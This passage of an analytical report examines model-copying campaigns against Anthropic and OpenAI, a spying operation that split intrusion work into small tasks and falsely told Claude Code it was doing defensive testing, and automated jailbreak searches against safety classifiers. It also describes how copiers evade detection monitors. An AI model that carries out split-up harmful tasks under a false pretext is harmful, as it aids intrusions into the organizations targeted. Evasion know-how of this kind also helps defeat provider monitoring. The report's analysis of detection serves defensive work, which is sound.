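In the tests described so far, researchers chose both the attacks and the benign traffic. Since late 2025, AI companies have also described attacks on their services by real organizations, mostly attempts to copy a model. The companies have published almost no error rates, but their reports show how well-funded attackers obtain access, how thinly they spread their requests and which evidence led to their detection.

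### Three campaigns against Claude

In February 2026, Anthropic said three Chinese AI companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax) were responsible for the 16 million exchanges it had counted. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it accused the companies of gaining access through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | What it was after | What tied the accounts to the company |
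|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, tool use, computer vision | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

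Anthropic lists three signs of copying: a huge volume of requests in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content that closely matches what is most valuable for training a model. A detector such as MMD can measure the first two without any information about the sender. The third requires some judgment about purpose. For example, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric. Those grades are useful for training another model by reinforcement learning, but a company that marks exams might send nearly the same requests.

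Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic then released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Many honest customers also switch on release day, so switching alone is weak evidence of model stealing. But MiniMax's switch shows that the people running such a campaign watch the service closely and can redirect their traffic within a day.

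### Cover traffic that other people pay for

The copiers bought access from proxy services, which resell Claude and other models through large networks of accounts. Anthropic calls these networks "hydra clusters" because a new account replaces each banned one. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with unrelated ones from other customers.

Researchers had simulated this kind of dilution with cover queries, but their attackers had to pay for every one. A reseller's other customers write and pay for their own requests, so a copier who shares the network with them gets natural cover for free. The earlier calculation, in which 90% cover made copying ten times more expensive, therefore doesn't apply to this copier. The number of other customers limits how much cover the copier has.

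Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, so they must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each, enough to fill two of the 1,500-query windows in the MMD tests. The accounts in the other two campaigns averaged fewer than 600. Anthropic said Moonshot's accounts were still hard to recognize as a single operation because they were of different types and reached Claude by different routes. Identifying which accounts belonged together was apparently harder than getting enough queries from each one.

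### What the queries revealed and what identified the senders

The content of the queries could show Anthropic that someone was probably collecting training data, and for which abilities, but not who was doing it. Anthropic bases its attribution on matching network addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors.

Some evidence falls between the two kinds. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronized traffic in identical patterns and shared payment methods. The timing comes from the query stream and the payment methods from billing records, and both helped to show that the accounts belonged together. Anthropic could then look for repetition across all of them.

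Anthropic has not explained which evidence raised the first alarm. A classifier may have flagged the prompts before investigators looked up the accounts, or a shared payment card may have led them to prompts that nobody had found suspicious. Unless the prompts raised the alarm, the campaigns are not evidence that query monitoring finds copiers unaided. Khilar's false alarms on benign accounts working through the same math problems are a reason to want account evidence, such as shared payment cards, in either case.

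Identity evidence can also stop working once attackers adapt. Metadata that leads to a named researcher suggests carelessness, and after February everyone concerned knew that Anthropic looks at it. A copier can avoid leaving such metadata without changing any prompts, so the copy gets no worse, whereas changing prompts to evade MMD made the copies in Liu's tests clearly worse.

### Larger and thinner campaigns

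Anthropic reported a bigger campaign four months later. In a letter of June 10, it accused operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), a Reuters story. In September, OpenAI described a campaign aimed at its models' protected reasoning, the internal working that it withholds from users. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) gives figures for that campaign.

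| Campaign | Period | Requests | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, against Anthropic | Not stated | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | Under 700 |
| Alibaba, against Anthropic | April 22 to June 5, 2026 | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | About 1,150 |
| Attempts to extract OpenAI's protected reasoning | July 24 and 25, 2026 | 16,000 | 4,000 | 4 |

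The Alibaba campaign averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account, which is no more than many people send when they use a chatbot at work. The campaign began two months after Anthropic announced new classifiers and stricter checks on the kinds of account that copiers most often abused. Those measures evidently didn't keep a determined copier out, though they may have made the accounts more expensive. They may also have helped Anthropic notice a campaign it would have missed a year earlier, so reported copying may have grown more than copying itself.

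OpenAI's case is more surprising because four prompts per account is far too few for any detector that keeps a separate history for each customer. OpenAI still recognized a common pattern across thousands of users, probably because the requests had such an unusual aim. Few ordinary customers try to extract a model's hidden reasoning, so there was little similar traffic to obscure them. The same monitor might well miss a copier who sends everyday coding questions. OpenAI has also repaired the flaw that the campaign exploited, so copiers now have less reason to send requests of this kind.

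It is unclear how quickly OpenAI noticed the campaign. OpenAI dates the earliest activity it observed to the first week of July, and it had fully stopped the campaign by July 28, when the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. Investigators often find the start of an attack only by searching old records, so OpenAI may have noticed the campaign almost immediately or only after most of those four weeks had passed.

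OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot but was unsure whether all of it was related. Johnson points out that OpenAI published no technical evidence for the link. OpenAI declined a request for more information "for security reasons".

According to Lawfare, Google reported a much smaller campaign in February 2026 that had sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini models. The same month, OpenAI sent US lawmakers a memo accusing DeepSeek of using "obfuscated methods" to get past OpenAI's defenses, as The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports.

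### The US agencies' advisory

In September 2026 three US security agencies made the accusations official in a joint advisory (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). It names the four companies above, along with StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies accuse the six of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

The advisory also describes how copiers avoid detection. Some of the resellers they use automatically obscure information about the user, which removes part of the evidence behind Anthropic's attributions. The copiers' software switches to another route when a provider blocks one. The copiers also check the quality of the answers to find out whether the provider has started to tamper with them. This resembles OARS, the attack that learned from an image detector's rejections, except that the copiers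 get their feedback from the answers.

The agencies recommend that providers look for anomalous prompts, accounts and networks, including new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and subscriptions with far more use than expected for their price. They also recommend that providers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers, and compare records with other model companies, cloud platforms and resellers.

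Signs based on each account's traffic volume would probably catch a premium subscription shared by a team of developers, but would do less against a campaign spread evenly across accounts at 26 exchanges per account per day. A copier may not notice altered answers at once, but the agencies themselves describe copiers who check for them. A wrongly suspected customer has no reason to check and would get worse answers. Comparing records across companies addresses the linkage problem most directly, since a copier who uses several companies' services may be careless on only one.

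Some of the advisory's details need caution, because its list of distilled models can't be right as written. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, both after that period, and the advisory itself dates R1 to early 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, or combined several campaigns into one.

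### The replies, and some evidence from outside

The accused companies have said little in public, and most replies have come from the Chinese government. Alibaba did not immediately respond to questions about Anthropic's letter. After the advisory, a commerce ministry spokesperson called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times). In July the ministry had gone further, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

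This reply answers only part of Anthropic's complaint. Distillation is common, but Anthropic also objected to fraudulent accounts and broken terms of service.

CyberScoop reported that in July Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, accused Moonshot of building its K3 model by distilling Anthropic's Fable. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes researchers who saw no evidence for this, some of whom pointed to K3's technical innovations. The September advisory repeated the accusation.

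The best evidence from outside the American companies is a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), another Reuters story. It describes distillation as mainstream industrial practice in China. Some researchers wrote about it openly. In November 2024, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turning them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's models.

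Documents like these confirm that Chinese developers train on American models' answers, but they don't show that anyone used fraudulent accounts, or how much the practice contributed to a particular product. They also show how small a useful collection can be. Five thousand answers are about 0.03% of the exchanges in Anthropic's February report, and 50 accounts could collect them with 100 requests each. The provider sees only the first use of each answer, but a former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal lies in paying for a difficult answer once and then reusing it.

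Reuters also reported on talks in Chengdu in July 2026, where US officials warned that some of this activity could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side was open to acting against actual theft but made no concrete commitments. One US official said Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Query logs can't resolve this disagreement, because they record which answers were sent out but not how much those answers improved the model trained on them.

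### A spying operation in small pieces

The best-known real case of a harmful task split into parts is a spying operation that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about thirty organizations and broke into a few of them. Its operators divided the work into small technical tasks, many of which a real security tester could have requested, and told Claude that it was helping a security company with defensive testing.

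Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 because it was so persistent. The company spent the next ten days working out its extent, linking evidence from different sessions and banning accounts as it identified them. The clustering monitor that Brown and colleagues published in May 2026 is meant to do some of this linking automatically.

The case is encouraging for monitors of this kind, within limits. At its peak the operation made thousands of requests, often several per second, because it was attacking thirty organizations. This gave investigators many requests to link together. The split tasks in Sun and colleagues' benchmark need only about four requests each, which would give investigators almost nothing to link. The group had also already broken into some organizations before it was detected.

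### Two jailbreak searches without bans

Searches for jailbreaks can take even more queries. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, reported in February 2026 that an automated search had found jailbreaks for two classifiers in commercial use after about 660,000 and 800,000 queries, on accounts exempt from bans. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* recommends monitoring interactions in batches, because defenses that judge them one at a time have difficulty stopping such a search.

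AISI notes that a standard account, without this exemption, would probably be banned after repeated flags, and counts such bans as a simple form of batch-level monitoring. The query counts therefore measure how hard the classifiers were to beat when nobody acted on the flags. They don't show whether the search would have succeeded against the whole system an ordinary customer faces.

In principle, a stream this long should be easy to detect. By the earlier formula, with *χ²* = 1 and *g* = 0.1, an attacker would need about 22 trillion queries in all to guarantee cover for 660,000 attack queries. In practice, the outcome again depends on how many accounts the attacker has. Suppose the classifier flagged half of the 660,000 queries and the provider closed each account after 50 flags. The search would use up 6,600 accounts, far more than most individuals could obtain, but only about a quarter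 of the number that Anthropic counted in the Alibaba campaign. A provider that also linked the accounts could stop the search much sooner. AISI's recommendation is a reasonable inference from its results, but AISI did not report testing a batch-level monitor against an attacker trying to evade it.

### Missed campaigns and unpublished false alarms

The cases above include only copying that somebody noticed, so they can't show what share of copying the providers catch. A copier who sent ordinary-looking requests from accounts that were hard to link would not appear in these reports. The known campaigns may also be unusually clumsy, in which case the telltale signs are mistakes that better copiers avoid.

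Providers could estimate how many copiers they miss by comparing lists of those they have found, much as biologists estimate an animal population from two separate catches. Suppose one company finds ten groups of copiers, another finds eight, and four are on both lists. The first company has found half of the second's groups, so if it has also found half of all groups, there are about 20, and both companies have missed six. The true number would probably be higher, because both companies tend to find the most conspicuous groups. The method also requires the companies to search independently, but they now share leads, which surely helps them catch more copiers while making it harder to estimate how many they miss.

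False alarms are just as hard to judge from outside. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published how many honest customers its detectors flagged. If OpenAI was wrong about 5% of the 15,000 users it considered suspicious, 750 of them were innocent, and the company itself was unsure that all of the activity belonged together. On a reseller's network, it isn't clear what counts as a false alarm, because one account may carry requests from a copier and several unrelated customers. When the provider bans the account, those customers lose access too, and some of them may not know that the reseller was breaking the rules.

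The companies and governments involved also have an interest in how these incidents are portrayed. Anthropic used its February announcement to argue for export controls on advanced chips, and addressed its June letter to two senators shortly before a hearing on AI. The Chinese government has an equally clear interest in defending its own industry. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes skeptical commentators who pointed to complaints about Anthropic's own data collection, such as a case over scraping Reddit. It also mentions Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books. When the article appeared, Anthropic had announced no lawsuit against the three companies, so no court had examined its evidence.

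These interests affect some claims more than others. A provider can count the exchanges and accounts on its own service, and it would gain little by inventing them. It can't directly observe how much the copying helped Chinese companies, and that question is much more political. Claims about who did the copying fall between these two, because they rest on records that only the provider holds. If the provider published those records, outsiders could check the claims, but future copiers would also learn what to hide.
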